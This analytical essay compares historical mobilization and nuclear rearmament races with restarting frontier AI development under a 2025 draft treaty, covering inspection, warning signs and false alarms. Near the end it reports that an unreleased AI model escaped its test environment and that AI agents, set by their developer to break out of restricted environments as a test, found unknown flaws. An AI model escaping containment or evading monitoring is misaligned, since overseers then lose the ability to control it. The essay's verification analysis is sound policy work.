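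The cabinet's resolution of 4 June referred to preventing an imminent attack, and people have called the war preemptive ever since. Kurtulus rejects the label, arguing that the crisis had eased in its last week. By his account, Egypt had relaxed its emergency rules, its best armored division was in defensive positions behind the Sinai passes, and its vice president was due in Washington on 7 June. New Politics' *Looking Back June 1967 Middle East War* similarly argues that the new defense minister, Moshe Dayan, worried less about an Egyptian attack than about Egypt becoming "fully fortified."

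The cabinet transcripts, which were still secret when Kurtulus wrote, mostly support this reading. They include some reports of Egyptian commandos preparing to attack, but the recurring argument is that Israel would suffer heavier losses if it fought the same war later. This was preventive reasoning, over a period of weeks rather than the years the German general staff had considered. The cost of keeping the reserves mobilized shortened the time Israel had for diplomacy and forced it to choose between fighting and sending its men home. The blockade made sending them home look like a defeat, and the exposed Egyptian airfields made the likely losses from fighting look acceptable. Without the blockade and the exposed airfields, the reservists' fatigue might have been a reason to settle.

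### 1973

Six years later a surprise attack was less dangerous for Israel. It had captured Sinai, so an Egyptian attack would begin at the Suez Canal, far from Israeli cities. In the spring of 1973 Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and Israel raised its readiness at some expense, but no war came. This increased the influence of the intelligence officers who had doubted the danger. When the signs returned in the autumn, these officers doubted it again, and the government ordered a large call-up only on the morning of 6 October, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

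Even then the government refused to strike first. Sudetic, in *Pre-Emption and Israeli Decision-Making in 1967 and 1973*, argues that Israel's leaders no longer thought the state's survival was at stake, because they had territory to give up and great confidence in their army. Prime Minister Golda Meir also feared losing American support. In the terms used above, L had fallen and F had risen. The spring alert also shows that a government that has paid to mobilize for a false alarm will be slower to mobilize for the next alarm, even though that one may be real.

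### India's slow march to the border

On 13 December 2001 five gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in New Delhi, killing eleven people, according to *Deterrence Adrift* (2016). India blamed two militant groups based in Pakistan and believed the Pakistani security establishment was behind them. On 18 December it began Operation Parakram, its largest mobilization since the 1971 war. India demanded that Pakistan ban the two groups, hand over twenty wanted men and stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir.

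The Indian army kept its defensive units, the "holding corps," near the border. Its attacking forces were three "strike corps," each built around an armored division and based deep inside the country. According to The Diplomat's *Is the Indian Military Capable of Executing the Cold Start Doctrine* (2019), the whole movement of 500,000 troops and three armored divisions took three weeks. Pakistan's army, most of which is stationed near the border, can reach its wartime positions in about three days.

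In *An Overview and Assessment of the Indian Army's Cold Start Strategy*, Ladwig (2008) describes how American and British officials used the time to urge India to hold off until Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had spoken to his country. The United States was fighting in Afghanistan from bases in Pakistan and did not want Pakistani troops to leave the Afghan border to face India. On 12 January 2002 Musharraf denounced terrorism carried out in the name of Kashmir and promised a crackdown on militant groups, which made an attack on Pakistan much harder to justify.

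Accounts differ on whether India's strike corps reached the border before Musharraf's speech, although the usual story is that they arrived too late. Ladwig says they took "nearly three weeks," which would put them there by about 8 January, several days before the speech. RUSI's *India and the Four Day War* gives nearly a month, which would put their arrival just after it. If Ladwig is right, the tanks may have been at the border but not yet ready to attack. If they were ready, India chose to wait for Musharraf, and the slow trains explain only why it was so easy to ask India to wait.

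The crisis flared up again in May, when gunmen attacked an army camp at Kaluchak, near Jammu, and killed about thirty people, many of them soldiers' wives and children. This time the army was already in place, and India threatened war. In June an American envoy, Richard Armitage, obtained a promise from Musharraf to end the infiltration permanently. India withdrew its forces in October, after a ten-month standoff that had cost it an estimated $2 billion.

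India's leaders called the operation a success for coercive diplomacy, but Shankar Roychowdhury, a former army chief, called it a "pointless gesture." Pakistan had not handed over the wanted men, and deaths from terrorism in Kashmir kept rising. Ladwig quotes a history of the operation in which Sawhney and Sood complain that the government never told the army what it was supposed to achieve.

India's army could stay at the border for ten months because it consisted of professional soldiers, who would have been paid anyway and didn't have to leave civilian jobs. The expense eventually pushed India to make a decision, and it chose to withdraw. This is consistent with the Israeli case. Readiness that a country can't sustain sets a deadline, but what the country does at the deadline depends on what it would lose by standing down.

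### Slow trains or nuclear weapons

India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. RUSI reports that some observers think these weapons restrained India in 2002, while others credit pressure from Washington. *Cold Start* (2020), an article in a Pakistani military journal, argues that the American pressure would have mattered less if the Indian army had moved faster.

The two halves of the crisis allow a rough test of how much the delay mattered. In December and January it plainly helped, because it gave foreign governments time to act while India was still angry and had international sympathy. It cannot explain India's restraint in May and June, when the strike corps had been at the front for months. The most obvious alternative explanation is the danger of nuclear war. That danger was also a large part of why Washington worked so hard on the crisis, so the two explanations are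 hard to separate.

Nuclear weapons had not prevented all fighting, however. In 1999 the Indian and Pakistani armies had fought for weeks around Kargil, in Kashmir, though India deliberately stayed on its own side of the Line of Control. Most likely, nuclear weapons made both governments want a way out in 2002, and India's slow mobilization helped them find the first one.

### Cold Start

The Indian army concluded from the same events that it had been too slow. General Sundararajan Padmanabhan, its chief during Parakram, asked in an interview quoted in Kanwal's *Cold start* why the holding corps near the border could not do the strike corps' job "from a cold start." In April 2004 the army announced a plan named after this phrase.

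Eight smaller "integrated battle groups" would replace the three strike corps. Each would be about the size of a division, with its own tanks, infantry and artillery, and would be stationed closer to Pakistan. Within 72 to 96 hours of an order, three to five of them would cross the border and seize strips of land 50 to 80 kilometers deep, which India could trade for concessions. The planners hoped to finish before the United States or China could intervene, and to take too little land to provoke a nuclear response from Pakistan.

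The army's view that slowness had deprived India of a victory was not entirely disinterested. Many officers believed that the long wait in 2002 had given politicians time to lose their nerve, and Ladwig detects an unspoken assumption that a fast enough operation would leave politicians no chance to call it off. Sazonov was also trying to prevent a cancellation in July 1914 when he told the Russian chief of staff to disappear for the rest of the day. The Indian army was also losing budget share to the air force and navy, and a doctrine built around fast tanks helped it argue for buying more of them.

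Ladwig's main objection is that a limited war requires each side to understand what the other is doing, while Cold Start depended on confusing Pakistan. Eight battle groups are harder to watch than three corps, and an advance of 80 kilometers might not look limited to Pakistan. In earlier wars neither army had advanced more than 15 or 20 kilometers, and several large Pakistani cities lie near the border. Pakistan's nuclear planners had said they might use their weapons if India took much of the country's territory or destroyed much of its army.

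For years there was little sign that India could carry out the plan. In 2008 Ladwig judged that it was more than a decade from completion. By the estimates he collected, the army had a tenth of the self-propelled guns and less than 15 percent of the helicopter lift it needed, and was 11,000 junior officers short. The air force did not want to tie its aircraft to the army's columns. The Stimson Center (2010) found the army unchanged on paper, with the same number of troops as in 2003 and still three strike corps. According to *From Cold Start to Cold Strike*, published by the Pakistani institute CISS, India would in any case have had to move fuel, ammunition and air defenses forward before attacking, which Pakistan would have noticed.

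Indian army chiefs gave conflicting accounts of whether Cold Start existed. General V. K. Singh publicly denied that it did, though he admitted to a "pro-active strategy," and a later chief, Bipin Rawat, acknowledged it in 2017. India did not send in its army after gunmen from Pakistan killed more than 160 people in Mumbai in November 2008. In 2019 and again in May 2025, it answered attacks with aircraft and missiles, which do not need three weeks to reach the border. The fighting in 2025 lasted four days, so diplomats had only that long to work while it was under way.

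Pakistan developed a weapon to stop the battle groups without waiting to learn whether they existed. The weapon was Nasr, a short-range missile with a low-yield nuclear warhead meant for use against an invading army, and Pakistan first tested it in 2011. As far as the Stimson Center could tell, India had not formed any of the battle groups as of 2010.

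## Rearmament races in a world without nuclear weapons

The mobilizations of 1914, 1967 and 2001 moved existing armies toward a border. Thomas Schelling argued that countries could also race to rebuild weapons they had given up. If every nuclear power dismantled its bombs, each would still know how to build more, and in a crisis each might suspect that a rival had already started rebuilding.

Schelling first made this argument in 1962, in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament." He returned to it in 1966 in *Arms and Influence*, which also discusses the railways of 1914, and again in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). By then Henry Kissinger and three other American elder statesmen had called for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and President Barack Obama had endorsed the goal. Schelling complained that the advocates never explained why a world without nuclear weapons would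 be safer than one with some.

### What a disarmed country still has

In 1976, a couple of years after India exploded its first nuclear device, Schelling asked what it meant to say that India "had" the bomb. He compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army, and answered that it doesn't really, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. On this view, a government has a schedule of how many weapons it could produce by what date. The United States had needed about five years to build its first two. Schelling thought that a disarmed India might need only a few weeks, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies.

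A treaty can lengthen these schedules but can't eliminate them, because the knowledge remains after inspectors close the plants, and some of the material may too. Schelling pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. He expected any "responsible" government to make sure it had some available, because it would have to assume that others were doing the same.

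He may have made this sound too easy. No government would leave plutonium unguarded, and guards, laboratories and experts rehearsing their work are easier to find than the metal. But O'Hanlon (2010) notes in *Thinking About Global Zero* that detectors can pick up well-shielded material only within a few dozen meters, and that inspectors usually need a spy or a defector to tell them where to look.

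### The first few weapons

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two disarmed countries start rebuilding on the same day. Country A keeps a small team ready, finishes two weapons in the third week, and adds two a week after that. Country B has more industry but a slower start. It finishes nothing until the sixth week and then builds five a week.

| Weeks after both start | A's weapons | B's weapons |
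|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 12 | 15 |

A has nuclear weapons for three weeks before B has any, though B is ahead by the eighth week. In the passages from *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reprints, Schelling wrote that such "asymmetrical lead times" could be decisive, because the side that expected to have the first few dozen megatons would expect to dominate the other.

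He imagined several ways for A to use its three weeks. It could bomb B's laboratories and plants, go on building, and demand surrender. It could threaten to attack unless B let in inspectors, or saboteurs, to find everything B needed to rebuild. Or it could try to kill B's leaders. A could describe any of these as self-defense, since B was rebuilding too.

Rather than wait for this, B could attack A's facilities with ordinary explosives or commandos, and A could do the same to B. Schelling compared nuclear facilities in such a war to the king in chess. Neither side would need to defeat the other's army if it could win the rearmament race.

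B's other protection is to start early. If it starts four weeks before A, its first five weapons will be ready a week before A's first two. But A can work this out, which gives A a reason to start even earlier. The Russian general staff reasoned like B in 1914 and began its preparations early because its army was slow. Schelling therefore expected that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis" and that disarmed countries would keep hair-trigger plans for rebuilding, hold practice drills, and choose targets in each other's territory in advance.

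Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, had similar fears in 1960. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, discusses him among other critics of disarmament in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010). Kahn thought that a country with a lead might believe it was performing "a great public service" by eliminating its opponent and so ending the arms race. He also thought that cheating would matter more as arsenals shrank. Twenty hidden warheads would add only 2 percent to an arsenal of 1,000, but they would give their owner a monopoly if every other country had disarmed.

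Schelling worried most about a major war that had broken out or looked imminent. In the earlier calculation, a state waits as long as P × L < F. A government already at war has little to lose by breaking a disarmament treaty, so F is small, and it has good reason to think its enemy is rearming, so P is high. In an ordinary dispute, both sides would still value the treaty, so F would be larger. Schelling's argument is persuasive about wars, but "every crisis" is probably an exaggeration.

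### The promise to rearm in answer

The ability to rebuild nuclear weapons might also discourage any country from rebuilding first. This idea is almost as old as the bomb. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written for the American government, proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The authority could not stop a country from seizing the plants on its own soil. According to Ford, the report dealt with this by spreading the plants among the major countries, so that if one seized its plants, the others could seize theirs and none would gain a lasting advantage. In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell wrote that "factory would deter factory" when he revived the idea as a way to abolish nuclear weapons.

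Schelling also thought that former nuclear powers might deter each other from rearming by making it known that they would respond promptly. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of an essay he published in 1960, describes a milder arrangement of this kind, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspections. Each probably expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. The arrangement lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union began testing again and the United States followed within weeks.

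Neither side lost much by waiting to see what the other would do about tests, because both already had large arsenals. A few weeks' lead in rebuilding from nothing could matter far more. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whom Ford quotes, objected that factories cannot deter other factories "from producing their goods." He also worried that a country might quickly seize territory, such as Hamburg, before its rivals had rebuilt any nuclear weapons, and that they would then have to threaten nuclear war to get it back.

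Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on "virtual" nuclear arsenals, thought a race to rebuild would be fairly safe because no government was likely to adopt a doctrine of launching weapons as soon as it had assembled them. Ford doubts that a doctrine would restrain a government that was briefly ahead and could see its enemy catching up. Ford is more convincing, because the temptation to attack comes from the three weeks in the table, not from either side's doctrine. That temptation would disappear only if B's facilities could survive an attack.

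A country's means of rebuilding are hard to both protect and inspect. The country can protect them by hiding them, but inspectors have to know where they are, and an attacker might learn whatever the inspectors know. Schelling made the same point about warheads in supervised storage.

He also saw that a promise to answer rearmament might not reassure a rival, because the country making it might mean to build one weapon quickly and use it on the rival's nuclear facilities. The rival would have trouble telling this from an effort to restore the balance, just as an observer in 1914 could not tell from a railway timetable whether an army meant to defend a border or cross it.

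### Rearming together

Schelling's other suggestion was that the two sides might agree to rearm together. Under what he called a crash "rearmament agreement," each would build an arsenal just large enough to deter the other, and the inspectors who had been verifying disarmament would check the numbers as the arsenals grew. He was cautious about the idea, saying only that it "might, just might" work.

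In the invented race above, A would have to stop at, say, ten weapons and let B reach ten too. A would give up its three weeks of dominance, but it has some reason to agree because B would otherwise overtake it in the eighth week. The agreement would be easier to reach before the race began, when neither side could be sure who would lead.

O'Hanlon, who supports abolition with reservations, wants the disarmament treaty itself to say when a country could rearm, for example after another country's violation. He would also have the United States keep dormant facilities and the means to reassemble a team of experts, so that it could build a modest number of warheads within months. He accepts that other countries might do the same, but he does not want any country to keep weapons material ready for use. If every country needed months to rearm, a government would have more time to investigate a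 suspicion before it had to act.

But O'Hanlon would also let countries rearm on "high suspicion," without hard evidence, and he wants the United States to reserve that right even if the UN Security Council rejects its case. This risks the kind of error Schelling described in 1960, in which a warning system mistakes a seagull for a bomber. If a country rearms because of a false suspicion, its rival then has good reason to suspect it of rearming.

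### What a rival should be able to see

Looking back on the Cold War in his 2009 essay, Schelling found two seemingly contradictory ideas about crisis preparations. One was that a country should prepare so discreetly that its enemy would not notice and take alarm, and the other was that its preparations should be so visible that the enemy could tell when it was *not* making any.

An enemy that cannot see a bomber leave its base will not be frightened that day, but it also learns nothing from a quiet airfield. A quiet airfield is more reassuring the more likely the enemy was to notice any activity. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is secretly rearming. If its inspectors would detect rearmament nine times in ten and they find nothing, it can lower its estimate to about 4 percent. If they would detect it only two times in ten, it can lower its estimate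 only to about 26 percent.

According to *Arms and Influence*, the Soviet Union apparently avoided any drastic alert during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, possibly to keep from making things worse. But Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command whose work Ford discusses, found that the Soviets apparently raised their alert levels in many other crises without American intelligence noticing. Those secret alerts didn't frighten anyone at the time, but if the Americans had known about them, they would have had less reason to trust the apparent lack of a drastic alert in 1962.

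Schelling thought that strategists had, on balance, agreed that a country should have as few crisis preparations to make as possible, so that it would have little to hide or show. A missile submarine already at sea comes close to this, but a disarmed country cannot, because everything it does to restore its deterrent is a preparation. If it acts in secret, it runs the same risk that Russia ran with its half-hidden measures of July 1914.

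### Would a few weapons be enough?

Alex Bollfrass, who worked on nuclear disarmament at the Stimson Center, answered Schelling within months. In *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009), he argued that Schelling overrated the value of a small nuclear arsenal. Such weapons are good at destroying cities, but Bollfrass cites the historian Ward Wilson's claim that destroying cities has never won a war. The burning of Atlanta and the loss of Richmond, for example, did not end the American Civil War. The South gave up only once its armies were trapped and sure to lose.

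Bollfrass also thought Schelling was wrong to assume that governments in a disarmed world would be as frightened as today's. In his view, countries would give up their weapons only after deciding that no one could rule the world with a few bombs. By then they would also have agreed on a swift conventional military response to violations, and relations between Washington and Moscow would have improved. He accepted that every responsible government would have a plan to rearm, but thought it would weigh the drawbacks before acting on it.

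In terms of the earlier calculation, Bollfrass thinks L is smaller than Schelling assumed, F is larger and P is lower. The effect could be large. With F at 40 and L at 100, a state moves once it sees more than a 40 percent chance that its rival will. With F at 50 and L at 60, it waits until the chance exceeds 83 percent.

His argument about L is the weakest. In Schelling's scenario, A's first targets are the few places where B is building weapons, so A does not need to win a war by burning cities. Half a dozen bombs might be enough if A knew where to drop them. B's government would also have to decide whether to call A's bluff, and the history of Atlanta might not reassure it much.

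Bollfrass has a stronger argument on F. Schelling himself doubted that an international force could credibly threaten nuclear attack on a major power that began to rearm. A threat to attack a few buildings with conventional weapons would be more credible. However, the country that carried it out would be fighting the kind of war over nuclear facilities that Schelling described, which is close to what the attack was meant to prevent.

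Disarmed states would plausibly be less fearful on the day they sign the treaty, but they might sign for other reasons. O'Hanlon lists the danger of theft and the unfairness of letting only some countries keep the bomb, and a government could care about both without trusting its rivals. Governments also change, and Schelling wondered what other nations would do if an American political party campaigned to leave the treaty.

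Bollfrass could answer that without better relations, nuclear weapons would not be abolished. That may well be right, and it makes his case hard to test. Relations have not improved in the way he had in mind. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes world politics as in turmoil and the expansion of nuclear arsenals as accelerating. These conditions also weaken Schelling's side of the comparison, since in 2009 he saw no arms race coming among the nuclear powers and was defending what he called "nuclear quiet."

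### Missiles off alert

Nobody has tried complete nuclear disarmament, but governments have argued for decades about a smaller step with a similar risk. Some American and Russian missiles are ready to launch within minutes. Since the end of the Cold War, reformers have proposed "de-alerting" them, for example by storing the warheads separately, so that nobody could launch them in haste or by mistake.

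Most of the figures below come from *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012), a study for the United Nations disarmament institute. The 72-hour lock comes from a proposal that a critic attacks in *War on the Rocks*.

| Weapons | Time needed before launch or return to nuclear duty |
|---|---|
| American land-based missiles on alert | About 2 minutes after crews receive the order |
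| American submarine missiles on alert | About 12 minutes after crews receive the order |
| Missiles locked under one proposal | At least 72 hours |
| Missiles whose warheads are in central storage | Days to weeks |
| NATO's nuclear-capable aircraft in 2012 | 30 days to a year |

The objection to de-alerting is that in a crisis both sides would hurry to put their missiles back on alert, and the first to finish could destroy the other's before they were ready to launch. Ford compares this to the Schlieffen Plan. The Pentagon rejected de-alerting on these grounds in 1999. The Obama administration rejected it again in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in NTI's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, arguing that an enemy might have an incentive to attack before "re-alerting" was complete.

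Schelling also worried that storing warheads apart from their missiles would make the weapons easier to disable. An enemy need only destroy the missile, the warhead or the means of bringing them together, and if many warheads share one storage site, it can disable them all at once.

Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a "straw man" because the United States and Russia already plan to send more submarines to sea in a crisis, disperse forces and load extra warheads. An opponent could easily mistake these steps for preparations to attack, so if a race to get ready is dangerous, the danger exists now. They are right, but the danger isn't necessarily as great now as it would be with all forces off alert. They estimate that in 2012 each side could answer a surprise attack with about 900 warheads already on alert. If all forces were off alert, the warheads that survived would probably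 include only 88 American and 37 Russian ones on land-based missiles.

They reply that even this would be enough. Using a Defense Department computer program, they calculated that 37 Russian warheads aimed at American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Bollfrass's view that small arsenals can't do much, at least if the question is what would frighten a government.

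Kristensen and McKinzie also work through a hypothetical case in which two countries have ten missiles each, all off alert. One country gets ready first and attacks, with a 95 percent chance of destroying each enemy missile. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one missile survives. Its ten warheads could destroy ten cities. They conclude that striking first would still be an unacceptable risk.

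The result depends on treating the ten outcomes as independent, like separate rolls of a die. If a common cause, such as the quality of the attacker's maps, decided all ten together, the chance of a survivor could fall as low as 5 percent. A government that was sure the enemy was about to strike might also accept a 40 percent risk to ten cities, because it would be comparing that risk with the greater risk of being attacked rather than with peace.

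Submarines give supporters of de-alerting a better answer. The Future of Life Institute argues that the United States has no good reason to put its land-based missiles back on alert in a crisis, because its submarines already deter an attack. If the missiles stay off alert, there is no race. Kristensen and McKinzie add that the submarines need not be on alert either, as long as enough are at sea where an enemy cannot find them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear De-Alerting Panel at the United Nations* reports that Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked for the Russian general staff, told the panel that both countries could cut alert levels significantly without making a crisis less stable.

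Past experience also supports them, though not decisively. General Colin Powell, then the top American military officer, warned around 1989 that putting nuclear weapons back on ships during a crisis could send an exaggerated signal. Two years later he ordered the weapons removed from the surface fleet anyway. The Soviet Union reciprocated, and no race to reload followed. But relations were improving, so neither side had much reason to reload.

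The two camps also disagree about which posture gives a president more time. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, told Congress in 2012 that prompt missiles give the most time, since a president can hold them back and still use them quickly. A group that included General James Cartwright, a former commander of American nuclear forces, said that a president warned of an attack would have at most twelve minutes to decide before losing much of the force. Prompt missiles do give a president more time in the days before a warning, as Payne said, but once a warning arrives they leave only the few minutes that Cartwright's group described.

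Blair had also argued, when writing about rebuilding from zero, that once a country had some ready weapons, they would serve as "ballast" and make the rest of the race less dangerous. Ford calls this an astonishing concession, because it implies that ready weapons are safer than none. That is a fair criticism of complete abolition, under which no country would have ready weapons when the race began. It is a much weaker criticism of taking land-based missiles off alert while the submarines stay at sea.

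## Restarting frontier AI and what a rival would see

Schelling's disarmed countries would have to rebuild their bombs. Under the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, the AI chips would stay in their data centers, and many would go on running existing models for customers. A government that wanted to restart development would have much less to rebuild, and its rival would have to notice that chips already in use had been switched to developing new models.

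The draft's commentary acknowledges this problem. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, leaving others plenty of time to step in. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips anyway because existing AI is useful, and they hope close monitoring will make up for the shorter warning.

### What the draft treaty requires

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It sets a stricter limit of 10^23 for further training of models that existed before the treaty, because many of those are already more powerful than anything it would let people train from scratch. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 operations. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 would have to show the code and data to the treaty's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to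 approve the run in writing. The technical body could make exceptions to these limits for work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

Each country would have 120 days to bring its larger groups of chips into declared facilities. It would update its list of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would watch the facilities in person and through tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared jobs to check the results. If the technical body could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

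An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would settle disputes by consensus. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could also order a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, the other side could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. But because decisions would require consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

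These deadlines are short for a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based their dispute procedure, allows ten days for an explanation. But large data centers work quickly. By their calculation, 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 of them would take

2 years × 16 / 100,000 ≈ 2.8 hours.

In five days they could do more than forty times the banned amount of computation, so a government could break the main limit before it had to acknowledge the first complaint. That would not necessarily give the country a decisive lead, since dozens of models had passed 10^24 operations before the treaty.

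The draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. If there is credible evidence that a state is doing so or "imminently intends" to, other parties may take "protective actions," which include military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort. Because the draft covers imminent intent, a country may respond to preparations before any illegal training has begun.

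A country could leave the treaty by giving twelve months' notice, but in that time it would have to hand over or disable all its larger groups of chips. Legal withdrawal would therefore be useless to a government that wanted to restart because it feared its rival already had. The draft also doesn't allow a limited restart in response to someone else's violation, like the one O'Hanlon suggested for nuclear weapons. Unless the Council agreed to raise the limits, any restart would look like a breakout.

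Countries might also disagree about whether one of them had properly left an agreement. For example, the United Nations still does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

### The steps of a restart

A government could take some of the steps below without the others, or for reasons unrelated to a restart. The construction times come from Finke, and the monitoring methods come mostly from the draft treaty. The other times are rough guesses, since no government has restarted AI development under a treaty.

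| Step | Time needed | What a rival could see | Innocent explanations | Can the state undo it? | Cost of keeping it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving chips from inference to training | Hours to days, or longer if the chips need new cabling | Inspectors could see it, but satellites probably could not | Approved training, safety tests | It can stop the run, but the improved weights remain | Worse service for customers |
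| Ending inspections | Hours | Obvious at once | A spying dispute, protecting military secrets | Inspectors can return, but they have missed some days | Sanctions and growing suspicion |
| Powering up stored chips | Days to weeks | Inspectors and power meters would show it | Replacing broken chips, rising demand | Yes | Electricity and cooling |
| Reloading weights | Hours | Very little from outside | Running or testing an older model | Yes | Very little |
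| Recalling researchers | Days to weeks | Interviews and employment records | Safety research, permitted medical work | Yes | Salaries, and work left undone elsewhere |
| Guarding sites | Hours to days | Satellites and local people would notice | Fear of sabotage or of a mistaken attack | Yes | Modest |
| Building data centers | About 4 months for the fastest so far; 12 months for the fastest planned at gigawatt scale | Satellites and power demand would show it | Growing demand for existing models | Slowly | Very high, though customers may pay for it |

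Building a data center is the easiest step for a rival to see but the least useful in a crisis that lasts days or weeks. Scher and colleagues say that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use. They add that intelligence services can probably find sites a tenth as large. Like Russia's planned railways before 1914, a new site would give a rival a preventive motive more than a preemptive one.

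The researchers are the closest equivalent to army reservists. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only some hundreds of them are critical to developing the most advanced models. That is few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. If a hundred former AI developers left their jobs in the same week, the rival would probably hear of it but might not learn why. A government that suspected its rival of cheating would want these experts to examine the evidence, and it would need the same people for a restart.

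Reloading weights would be much harder to notice. Weights are files, and a government that had kept those of its best earlier model could resume training from them instead of starting over. Loading the model would not break the treaty, but training it further beyond the limit would.

Extra guards at data centers are easy to see, but the reason for them is unclear. The treaty allows attacks on AI hardware in extreme cases, so a government would have good reason to protect its data centers whether it expected a false accusation or was about to restart. Schelling's example of city dwellers moving into shelters has the same ambiguity.

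Ending inspections is the clearest warning in the table, though even this could be innocent. A government might expel inspectors because it had caught one stealing military secrets, and the draft itself would give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites. Still, an innocent government would be foolish to end inspections in a crisis, because it would remove the best evidence of its innocence. The rival would then have to decide based only on satellites, intelligence reports and the government's assurances.

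### Moving chips from customers to training

Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips to answer customers' questions, and its government orders it to train a new model on them instead. The company first has to move the customers to other chips or turn them away. It then loads training software, data and usually the weights of an existing model. The chips process the data in batches, combining their results and adjusting the weights after each one. The company regularly saves copies of the weights so that a breakdown does not waste the whole run.

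The main physical difference between training a model and running it is in the connections between chips. A small group of chips can handle a user's request independently of other groups, but in large-scale training, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results. According to Scher and colleagues, training a model with 2025 methods requires much faster connections than running it does. The treaty's technical body could therefore require slow cables between groups of chips, which would still let them serve customers but would make large-scale training impractical.

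Such a rule would make a restart both slower and easier to see. Technicians would have to open the racks and replace cables or switches while foreign inspectors watched. Without slow cables, the operator might make the change entirely in software, and the inspectors would have to rely on network measurements, the operator's records and reruns of declared jobs.

Much less of the change would be visible from outside the fence. The building, cooling equipment and power lines would be the same. Satellites could show construction, new guards and perhaps more heat from chips that had been idle, but not which program a busy chip was running. Scher and colleagues write that measurements from the perimeter offer "some clues," but that reasonable assurance would probably require inspectors, cameras or monitoring devices on the chips.

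Hourly power data would be more useful to the rival. Customer demand usually rises and falls over the day, while a training run can keep chips busy through the night. Large training runs can also make many chips pause and resume together, which might show up as rapid swings in power use. Neither pattern would prove a restart, because a company might fill quiet hours with scientific calculations or run an approved training job at the same site. And if customers had already been keeping the chips fully busy, total power use might hardly change.

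If a large share of the chips stopped serving the public, customers would probably notice slower answers or tighter limits on use. This might be the first sign governments learned of, but ordinary technical faults and surges in demand have the same effect.

Some innocent changes could also be large. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety work. The company also introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. An outside observer would have trouble telling extra compute for safety from extra compute for training.

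Even a rival that knew exactly which chips were training might now miss a restart. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to superintelligence just by running. That judgment quickly became dated. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the company's own restricted environments, and that the agents found previously unknown flaws. Agents that can do that can probably help with other technical research too. A government could begin a restart by giving its existing models research to do, without switching any chips from inference to training. Inspectors would then need to know what the models were working on, which is much more intrusive to check.

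Better chips might eventually let states answer some of these questions with fewer inspectors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an extra processor on each AI chip that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing. An international body would keep a register of chip factories, chips and data centers, and national intelligence agencies would look for violations.

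Rivals would have to trust the processor, but each might suspect the other of tampering with it. One solution is for each side to supply its own processor and for the device to lock if the two processors' results differ. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop devices secure enough to resist a capable government.

### How ordinary behavior changes the reading

What a sign of a restart is worth depends on how often the same sign appears when nothing is wrong. Suppose that inspectors notice a large group of chips leaving customer service without notice. The rival has thought there was a 5 percent chance of a breakout in any given month, and it believes that 90 percent of breakouts would include this sign. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

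In 2,000 such months there would be 100 breakouts, and the sign would appear in 90 of them. If companies often move their chips around, the sign might also appear in 30 percent of the 1,900 months without a breakout, which is 570. Breakouts would then account for 90 of the 660 months with the sign, so the chance of a breakout after seeing it is about 14 percent.

If companies rarely do this, the sign might appear in only 95 of the innocent months, or 5 percent. The chance of a breakout given the sign would then be 90 out of 185, or about 49 percent. The suspected government may have done the same thing in both cases.

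At the earlier 40 percent threshold, a state would wait in the first case and move in the second. Rules that make ordinary behavior more regular, such as the treaty's requirement to report training runs in advance, would cut false alarms from 570 to 95, but they would also make each remaining alarm more frightening. A state that moved every time it saw the sign would still be wrong slightly more than half the time.

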